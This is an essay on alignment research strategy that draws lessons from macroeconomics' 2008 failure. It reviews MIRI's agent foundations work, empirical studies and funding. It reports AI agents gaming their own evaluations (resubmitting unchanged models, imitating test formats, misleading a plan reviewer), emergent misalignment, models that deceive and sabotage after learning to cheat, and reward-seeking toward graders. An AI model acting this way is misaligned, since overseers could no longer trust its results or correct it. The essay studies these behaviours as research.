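One of MIRI's numerical forecasts has yet to be resolved. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated how many years it would take AI to reach roughly human-level general intelligence. The median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher estimating 52.

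### Do language models refute the claim that values are hard to specify?

In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building so that the explosion throws her out. He used the example to argue that human wishes contain far more conditions than anyone can write down.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had weakened this lesson. The model answers as a sensible person would when asked whether the explosion is a good way to rescue someone's mother. Developers could therefore use a language model's judgement instead of a written list of values, and they got this ability well before anyone built a superintelligence.

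Yudkowsky and others from MIRI replied that they had never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda supports this reply. Its example of natural selection and contraception made the same distinction, so MIRI didn't invent it afterwards. But Barnett had accepted the point about understanding. He claimed that people had expected it to be hard to give a machine any usable account of what humans value, and that this had turned out to be fairly easy.

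I think Barnett is right about that narrower claim, at least for everyday cases. His argument is much weaker evidence about motivation, because a model can describe good behaviour accurately and then do something else, as a person can. His argument also doesn't show that the model's judgement would stay reliable if a much more capable system searched for plans that the model rates highly. Such a search could find the cases where the judgement is wrong, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

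The debate has since moved on to how closely an AI's motives need to match ours. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will produce alien motives and that these will be fatal in a superintelligence. Carlsmith criticises this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He hopes to control AI systems' motives and options well enough for people to use the systems' labour safely, which is a lower standard than giving them human values.

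### Why MIRI left the research, and who stayed

MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders set out to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". He was describing that programme, though people sometimes quote him as if he meant agent foundations.

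The 2024 update made policy and communications the top priorities. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had also been pleasantly surprised in 2023 by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk of extinction, so an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI now looked less hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than many of their colleagues and thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, but should first find ways to make people smarter.

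MIRI (2024) wrote more bluntly in its end-of-year update that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason, since MIRI expected to end the year with \$16 million, enough for about two years.

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the January update, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental staff, and wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply. A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it, so slow progress by a small group may only mean that the group is using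 the wrong concepts.

MIRI's decision depended on the time available as well as the odds of success. A theory that takes thirty years is no use if dangerous systems arrive in ten, so someone could stop working on agent foundations while still believing it is the right kind of research.

MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Demski described this in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) as the elimination of the team, and still had no funding that August. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

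No large organisation now hosts this work. Altair was pursuing it in 2025 and hoped the field would grow to as many people as once worked in nuclear physics. In Israel, ALTER (2024) reported continuing work on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to act when none of an agent's hypotheses describes the whole world correctly, and was splitting that work off from the rest of the organisation. It also looked forward to new funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. In March 2026, people on the forum LessWrong were discussing how to use AI for agent foundations. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, so their help could matter a good deal to such a small field.

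## Empirical alignment research: results and predictions

The simplest argument for starting with experiments is that a researcher experimenting on a small language model can often learn in an afternoon that an idea is wrong, while a theorist may need years to discover that an idea about agents is wrong. This speed matters most where people are bad at judging ideas without testing them.

### The case for experiment first

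In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many of the worst safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would find it hard to make progress on them without such systems to study. Experiments on a real system can also reveal features that nobody thought to include in a theory, because theorists have to decide in advance which features matter.

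Fast feedback also lets researchers correct mistakes quickly. Rosu and Wang's first two reward schemes produced an auditor that invented alarming findings. They didn't need a theory of why it did this to change the scheme. They had a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each separately, and they added target models with no hidden problems, so that false alarms lowered the auditor's reward. The resulting auditor, built on Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms.

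Researchers get no such warnings from a long argument. If an early step is wrong, the later ones may still look convincing. But fast feedback also draws researchers towards questions they can answer quickly, which may not be the most important ones.

### Ten failures that AI agents could measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked how much progress AI agents could make on their own on problems where results come back quickly. They picked ten faults that had public tests, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's training).

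For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and submitted it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

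$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the original model's result and $s_b$ is the result after training. A model that goes from 60 percent good behaviour to 80 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c_b$ over three to five tests. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on one test and 0.2 on another, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. If it closes 0.9 on one and none on the other, the mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the result on only one test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

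For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them also appeared in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

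This comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high.

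The agents seem to have won by trying many things rather than by having better ideas. Almost all their methods for sycophancy were versions of one published approach, and agents that started from a human's idea did about as well as those that chose their own. Anthropic had described a similar success in an earlier project on training a model without correct answers, in which nine agents closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained with correct answers. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about \$18,000.

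Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. In others, it imitated a test's format or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheats was reported as a method, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

They also had a current model try to align a more capable successor, which is closer to what AI companies may soon need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the early version's score in an audit of all ten faults to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. However, Sonnet had been working towards that audit, so the 65 percent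 may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

### Research that nobody can score quickly

The agents could work this way because they had a score to improve, but much of alignment research has no such score. Researchers can't train a model for half an hour to find out whether a plan for supervising superhuman systems is good, so someone has to judge the plan on its merits.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can make such judgements. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments, asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, and used the scores to choose 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers would have picked the same proposal about 77 percent of the time.

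The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs of proposals, and the others did about as well as random guessing. Guessing on that many pairs would score between roughly 40 and 60 percent in 19 tests out of 20, so even Fable 5 was only just better than chance. Some models changed their answer when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

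Before any discussion, two researchers who had read the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues got the 77 percent figure by further restricting the comparison to pairs of proposals with large differences in score. The models were therefore failing at a task that people also find hard, and much of what looks like good judgement about research directions may be personal taste.

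*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research over to AI could produce badly misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. It says this could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work, because the AI could make mistakes that humans don't notice, and each new generation of systems would rely on the safety case for the last.

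It is also a problem, though a smaller one, for the case for experiments. Experiments can show which of 150 training methods reduces sycophancy, but not that sycophancy was the right thing to work on.

### A result that experts did not expect

Experimenters who understand their models well should be able to predict the results of a new experiment. The best-known test of this is *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in February 2025.

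Researchers further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. Yet the trained model sometimes produced statements that AI should enslave humans, or dangerous advice for someone who said they were bored. It gave such answers to selected questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

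To find the cause, the researchers trained other copies of the model on slightly different examples. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a copy trained on the same insecure code with the users' requests changed to ask for flawed code for a security class. The code therefore couldn't be the whole explanation, and it also mattered whether writing it was harmful.

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues gave safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They weren't asked for probabilities, so their ratings don't show exactly how wrong they were. But the ratings are much better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would have said they had expected the results. Theorists hadn't foreseen the result either.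 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted it, and thought it might be good news because it suggested that different kinds of good behaviour were linked inside the model.

Later experiments supported something like that explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with villains and other immoral characters in the text the model had learned from. The model misbehaved when they strengthened the pattern and behaved better when they weakened it. A language model learns to imitate many characters, and training on harmful code seems to have made one of the worse ones more prominent.

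Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then asked why the model didn't learn to write bad code and stay pleasant otherwise. Using bad medical advice instead of code, they produced a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, but they had to penalise it for changing on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the misbehaviour spread again. Misbehaving in general required a smaller change to the network than misbehaving only on medical questions.

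If this account is right, the meaning of an action should matter more than the action itself. Anthropic tested this in November 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared.

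Good behaviour should spread in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training models to be truthful, open to correction and clear about their uncertainty improved their results on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public tools. The training worked on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but had a much weaker effect on other models they tried. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

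Within two years, researchers had gone from surprise to an explanation that suggests useful remedies. They still can't predict how strongly a given trait will spread in a given model without training the model and checking. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests that vocabulary is part of the problem, because good science often needs the right concepts first and the ones used for language models are probably poor. The theorists at MIRI had long argued much the same about agents.

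### Measuring and predicting how traits spread

*Reward-seeking* is a trait that researchers would especially like to predict. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader, usually a program or another model, accepts its work. The model might learn to aim at doing the task, or it might learn reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the grader accepts. Both aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader accepts the right things.

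*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this with an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

Moving the coin away from the right-hand wall tests which of the two an agent is pursuing. Højmark and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by changing what a model has learned about its grader's preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, graders might prefer short answers and users long ones, and the other set would reverse these preferences. If the model is guided only by users' preferences, each copy will follow those and ignore the grader's. If 70 percent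 of answers are short when graders prefer short answers and 40 percent are short when graders prefer long ones, the 30-point difference shows that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why it uses training to give the model beliefs about what the grader likes, instead of stating them in its instructions. A model that reads such a statement may guess that it is in a test, and models that recognise tests behave differently in them. Beliefs that come from training don't give the model this clue.

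Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. These versions often followed the grader over users or developers, and later ones did so more than earlier ones.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported trying the same thing on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, so researchers need to know what makes the difference. It doesn't refute the result for o3, because the two models differ in size, training tasks and much else.

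This is where theory can help. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues recovered for language models, gives the change in how common a trait is over one step of training:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Let $z$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then $\bar{z}$ is the share of answers that have the trait. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $w$, which is larger for answers that earn more reward. The average of $w$ is $\bar{w}$. The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward are associated.

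Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers are correct and flattering, 10 percent correct and plain, 20 percent wrong and flattering, and 40 percent wrong and plain. Half of the answers are flattering. Let $w$ be 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. The average of $w$ is 1.4, its covariance with flattery is 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises by $0.1/1.4$, or about 7 percentage points. If flattery were equally common among correct and wrong answers, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at half.

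Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a similar accounting method called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method splits the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it, so that a developer can see which pressure to remove. The paper also predicts that, if the amount of computing stays fixed, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

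Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one kind of task, a model can practise a trick that works only for that task 10,000 times. If they are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, it can practise each such trick only 100 times. But working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so the model can still practise that 10,000 times.

The earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows what else the prediction depends on. It resembles an equation that biologists use for competing types:

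$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L)$$

Here $p$ is how often the model reasons about reward, $s_R$ is how well it does when it reasons that way, and $s_L$ is how well it does when it uses task-specific tricks. Reward-seeking becomes more common while $s_R$ is larger than $s_L$. Both skills improve with practice, so this can happen because reward-seeking works better at the start or because it improves faster. A variety of tasks favors reward-seeking only if practice at working out what one grader rewards carries over to others. Otherwise, a model trained on 100 kinds of task has to work out 100 graders separately.

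A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, carries over between tasks. More varied training should therefore also strengthen general skills that developers want, though the theory doesn't yet predict which of these will gain most. The same reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small models in which researchers can set the relevant quantities, because testing them in large companies' training runs would be hopelessly difficult.

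Even so, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same number of attempts, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many. The developer could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to see which copy sides more with its grader. Before this theory, there was little reason to expect the variety of tasks to affect this. Companies have good reasons to keep making training more varied, so it would be useful to know the answer soon.

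### Does the field work on the wrong problems?

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In Wentworth's explanation, people who attempt the hardest problems mostly have nothing to show for it, so they give up or move to something easier. People who choose easier problems publish results, get funding and attract students, who then learn that this is what alignment research looks like. After some years the field consists mainly of work on problems that somebody could solve, even if nobody was lazy or dishonest. Wentworth recommended recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who might be able to make progress on the hardest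 problems.

Some of the evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues say they chose their ten faults partly because public tests already existed, and they warn that their agents would have nothing to improve if a failure were new or rare. The failures that worry Wentworth most, in systems much more capable than people, are of this kind.

One reply to the streetlight objection is that work on modest, tractable questions can reveal more than it set out to study. Betley, Evans and their colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. No theory had led them to look for it, and both theorists and experimenters had missed this fact about how training generalises.

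A second reply is that people may not be able to judge reliably which problems are important. Before discussing them, the researchers in TASTE agreed on which of two proposals was better barely more often than chance. They were comparing short proposals for experiments, so the result may not apply to whole research programmes. But someone who wants researchers to give up measurable progress for important problems ought to show that people can recognise those problems.

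A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a compromise in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, though they weren't writing mainly to answer Wentworth. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Many of its researchers had hoped to work out completely how a network works, but Nanda's team had found progress towards this disappointing. In one of their tests, a popular and elaborate technique was worse than a simple classifier at spotting users with harmful intentions.

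They proposed to start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, then choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it. They would try the simplest method first and use a complicated one only if it did better. By putting the importance of the problem before measurement, they accepted part of Wentworth's criticism. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that the more ambitious aim, a real understanding of networks, was still worth pursuing.

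Whether the compromise works depends on the stand-in task. Researchers who practise on lies they have trained a current model to tell will get quick feedback about those lies, but theorists usually doubt the link to scheming in a future system.

Some people hope to avoid the dispute by building AI systems good enough to solve the hard problems for us. Wentworth also rejected this plan, arguing in early 2025 that its most likely failure is that the AI produces research that looks good to its users but misses what makes the problems hard. Bowkis and colleagues later developed a similar worry from the experimental side of the field, and the TASTE results make that worry harder to dismiss.

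### Low risk and working methods

By 2026 AI companies had used methods from empirical alignment research on several generations of models, and the models had not caused a catastrophe. This may be evidence that the methods work.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capability rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

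Suppose that $m$ is the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if it could, and $c$ is the chance that it could. The risk of a catastrophe is $m \times c$. Let $m$ be 1 percent if alignment training works and 90 percent if it fails. With $c$ at 0.1 percent, the risk is 0.001 percent if the training works and 0.09 percent if it fails. A year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely in either case, so it gives the developer almost no evidence about whether the training worked. With $c$ at 50 percent, the risks are 0.5 and 45 percent. A year without a catastrophe would then be evidence that the training worked, but the developer would have to run a very large risk to get it.

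The quiet years are therefore evidence only of how alignment methods perform in calm periods. Controlled experiments provide better evidence because they compare a model with and without a method, and researchers can run them without waiting for a disaster. Chen and colleagues' agents made small models less deceptive, including on a test that nobody had optimised for. But they didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable.

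METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

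## Three lessons drawn from 2008, tested on alignment

Someone who knows what happened to macroeconomics might conclude that experiments are safer than elegant theory, that good results from quiet years mean little, or that a field should support several kinds of research. The first two lessons conflict, because most of alignment's good results come from experiments in quiet years. The arguments for these lessons are easier to judge as numbered premises. The versions below were constructed for this purpose and don't quote anyone.

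### Elegant theory failed, so favour experiment

1. DSGE models failed in 2008 because they were elegant formal theory.
2. Formal theory in alignment resembles DSGE models in the respect that made them fail.
3. Experiments don't have this fault.

Therefore alignment researchers should favour experiment over formal theory.

The benchmark model missed the recession because it lacked a mechanism, the financial accelerator, and not because it was too elegant. When Del Negro and colleagues added the accelerator, the model gave a useful forecast of the slump while remaining just as formal. Less elegant methods also missed the recession, including Edge and Gürkaynak's statistical model, which contained no theory of households or firms, and the forecasts professionals made a year ahead.

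Korinek could answer that the conventions of elegant modelling made this omission more likely, since they favour models in which the economy always returns to a steady state. That is a fair point, but it supports only the narrower claim that formal theory is risky when modellers choose what to include by convention and few people test the result.

Agent foundations and DSGE models both use idealised agents, but agent foundations has less influence. Central banks consulted DSGE models, so a missing mechanism could mislead the people setting interest rates. No AI company consults a theorem about logical induction when deciding whether to release a model. Errors in agent foundations may waste its researchers' careers, but only errors in the research that companies rely on could give anyone false confidence in a product.

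### Where the people and the money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations. It lists three of these organisations under agent foundations, with eight full-time equivalents in total. The Alignment Research Center, listed under theoretical research, adds four, bringing the total to 2 percent of the field. Some theorists work at organisations listed under other categories. Timaeus, for example, applies a mathematical theory of learning but is listed under interpretability. Including all eight of its staff would raise the share to about 3 percent.

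The figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications. Readers thought the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were too low, and correcting them would probably make the theorists' share even smaller. The field had been growing by 21 percent a year, so it may have had about 730 full-time equivalents by the autumn of 2026.

The *Shallow review* counts more broadly. Its figure of more than 500 for improving current models includes the companies' own post-training teams, which brings it close to the other survey's total for the whole field. Its estimates for seven theoretical agendas, including natural abstractions and proofs about agents that modify themselves, add up to between 11 and 70.

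Funding is growing faster than the number of researchers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these figures for the five largest funders in its list by expected 2026 giving that had also given money in 2025, plus the OpenAI Foundation, which had not:

| Funder | 2025, \$ million | Expected in 2026, \$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
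| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The bulletin doesn't separate theory from experiment, or research from policy work, so it doesn't show how much theorists receive.

One large grant does include theory. Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, with founders from Timaeus and the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its *Announcing our \$160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of \$108 million and another \$52 million that depends on its hiring and need for computing. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even if only half were theorists, those theorists would outnumber everyone in the 2025 list's agent foundations and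 theory categories.

For now, experiment has the position in alignment that DSGE models had in macroeconomics. Most alignment researchers do experimental work, and AI companies use the results when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Anyone who argues that alignment should favour experiment is therefore recommending what the field already does.

The two fields' positions aren't identical, because "experiment" covers much more than "DSGE model" does. Researchers who look inside networks, plant faults in models or try to provoke bad behaviour are less likely to all leave out the same thing than economists who start from one model. Resolution, however, believes that safety researchers at the AI companies have concentrated on too few approaches, most of them experimental. It was recruiting at the time, so it had a reason to see a gap, but the headcounts do show that few people work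 on theory.

### Quiet years hid a missing mechanism, so distrust present results

1. In the calm years before 2008, good results hid the fact that the standard models lacked a mechanism.
2. Results from present AI models also come from calm conditions.
3. Results from calm conditions say nothing reliable about dangerous ones.

Therefore alignment researchers should not rely on results from present models.

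The history in this argument is sound, although the DSGE forecasts were good only compared with their rivals. A year of ordinary use of present AI models without a catastrophe is evidence from calm conditions, since METR thinks the models' limited capability is the main reason the risk is low. In experiments, however, researchers can create trouble on purpose by tempting a model to cheat or training it on harmful examples, whereas economists could not start a bank run to see what would happen.

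Researchers still cannot test some dangerous conditions. Nobody can observe what a model does when it could defeat all its overseers until such a model exists, and running the experiment then might be disastrous.

Even in macroeconomics, researchers can learn something reliable about crises in calm conditions. Economists who wanted evidence about financial crises could have looked at emerging markets or the 1930s, but those who modeled rich countries mostly treated such crises as outside their field. Alignment researchers can similarly look for settings where a dangerous condition already exists in a mild form. Chen and colleagues did this when they had one Claude model train a more capable successor, since people will also be weaker than the superhuman systems they supervise.

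An invented example shows what is wrong with simply running more tests of the same kind. Let $g$ be the chance that a safety method that works in tests works for a reason that will still hold in dangerous conditions. Let $a$ be the chance of safe behaviour in those conditions if it does, and $b$ the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

$$g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

With $g = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.3$, the overall chance is 69 percent. If many further tests lead to improvements that raise $a$ to 0.99, it rises only to about 71 percent. But if researchers find good evidence that the method works for a lasting reason, so that $g$ is 0.9, the chance they should assign rises to about 89 percent. The evidence might instead lower $g$, and they would want to know that too.

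*Learning Theory*, UK AISI's list of research problems it would like people to solve, asks for this kind of evidence. It describes explanations of how models fail in unfamiliar situations as mostly "post-hoc stories" rather than theories that could have predicted the failure. One question is whether anyone can calculate a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further. Another is whether some measurable statistic rises when a model begins to conceal a goal of its own, and at what model size this happens.

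Resolution hopes for *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved them for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to do so either. It wants to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. These guarantees have the same weakness as logical induction. They may require more training than any company will pay for, so someone would still have to test the trained system.

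Researchers can learn a lot from current models, but they shouldn't treat another hundred good results as much stronger evidence unless those results come from new conditions or help explain why the method works.

### No single kind of model was enough, so support several

1. No single kind of model served every purpose in macroeconomics.
2. Alignment research has several purposes too.
3. Supporting several kinds of research protects a field when one of them fails.

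Therefore alignment funders should support several kinds of research.

The economic record supports the claim about models. Blanchard eventually distinguished five kinds of model. Economists who estimate the effect of house prices from regional data still need a model of the whole economy to work out the national effect.

Resolution argues for variety in alignment research without relying on 2008. Its founders don't know of any approach that is very likely to succeed alone, so they want a portfolio of theoretical and experimental projects, any of which could fail. They also expect the projects to fill gaps in one another's work. A theory of learning might show when in training a developer can most easily change a model's behaviour, but not which behaviour to aim for. Another example they give is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot mistakes.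 Game theory might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but the proof is no use if training never gets them to that strategy. Finding out whether it does requires learning theory and experiments.

Variety gives less protection than it appears to, though. In 2021 central banks were using several kinds of model, and nearly all of them missed the rise in inflation. If different approaches depend on the same assumption, they can fail together.

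Suppose that a funder supports ten projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Now suppose that all ten depend on a shared assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that each has a 20 percent chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

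$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 45\%$$

However many projects of this kind the funder adds, the chance can never exceed 50 percent.

For alignment theory, the obvious shared assumption is that there is enough time. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces a group that includes Demski and Garrabrant, so agent foundations has the support of a large organisation again. Gillen thinks the group's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it is generally a higher priority. A portfolio of only technical research would therefore leave out what one of Resolution's own theorists considers more important.

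A field also has to use the range of approaches it already has. The financial accelerator was in the literature for two decades before 2008, but the benchmark model left it out. Resolution plans to give its research directors considerable freedom over direction and hiring, which should preserve minority approaches but won't make AI companies consider them.

In 2026, the main constraint on supporting several approaches is a shortage of grantmakers and experienced researchers rather than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that each grantmaker the organisation fails to hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. One reader was puzzled by this and named five organisations that could each use another \$10 million straight away. Resolution acknowledges that it will compete with other new organisations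 for experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to train people at the start of their careers.

### Repeating experiments and surviving failures

All three arguments assume that alignment is enough like macroeconomics to learn from it. Alignment researchers are much better off in one respect, because they can repeat an experiment with one thing changed. For example, the study that found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave in general also tested which part of the training mattered. Economists can't rerun September 2008 with Lehman Brothers rescued, so they have to infer what would have happened from a model that is itself in dispute.

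This makes the missing-mechanism problem easier to solve in alignment, except when the mechanism only begins to operate at a higher level of capability than present systems have.

AI also changes much faster than an economy. The Great Moderation lasted over twenty years, and another thirteen passed between the financial crisis and the inflation of 2021. AI companies replace their models within months. Researchers may discover bad habits sooner because false confidence has less time to build up, but their fixes also go out of date sooner. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to adapt benchmarks to each model because the tasks get easier as models improve. Speed also affects how researchers should organise themselves. Resolution argues that if separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for very few exchanges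 (six in three years).

The most serious difference is that macroeconomics survived its failure. Alignment researchers disagree about whether they would get a second attempt.

Some argue that a system capable of overpowering people could also prevent them from correcting it. Earlier tests would all have involved systems without this ability, so if the first system that had it turned out to be misaligned, people would have no chance to try again. Soares and Fallenstein insist on understanding a system before building it, which makes the most sense if this argument is right.

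Others expect many smaller attempts first. Companies release a new model every few months, and if each is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one should mostly work on the next. Failures would appear while people could still switch the system off, and developers would learn from them.

The pessimists reply that progress may not stay so steady. Today's models improve mainly because people give them new training and more computing power. A system that could keep learning by itself, without limit, might improve a lot between releases, just as humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Nobody can settle this by studying current models, because they don't yet learn in that way.

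A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that safety methods fail on one new model in ten, and that people notice and correct nine failures in ten before they do lasting harm. Each model then has a 1 percent chance of a failure that people can't undo. Over 20 models, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If people can't correct any of the failures, it is

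$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

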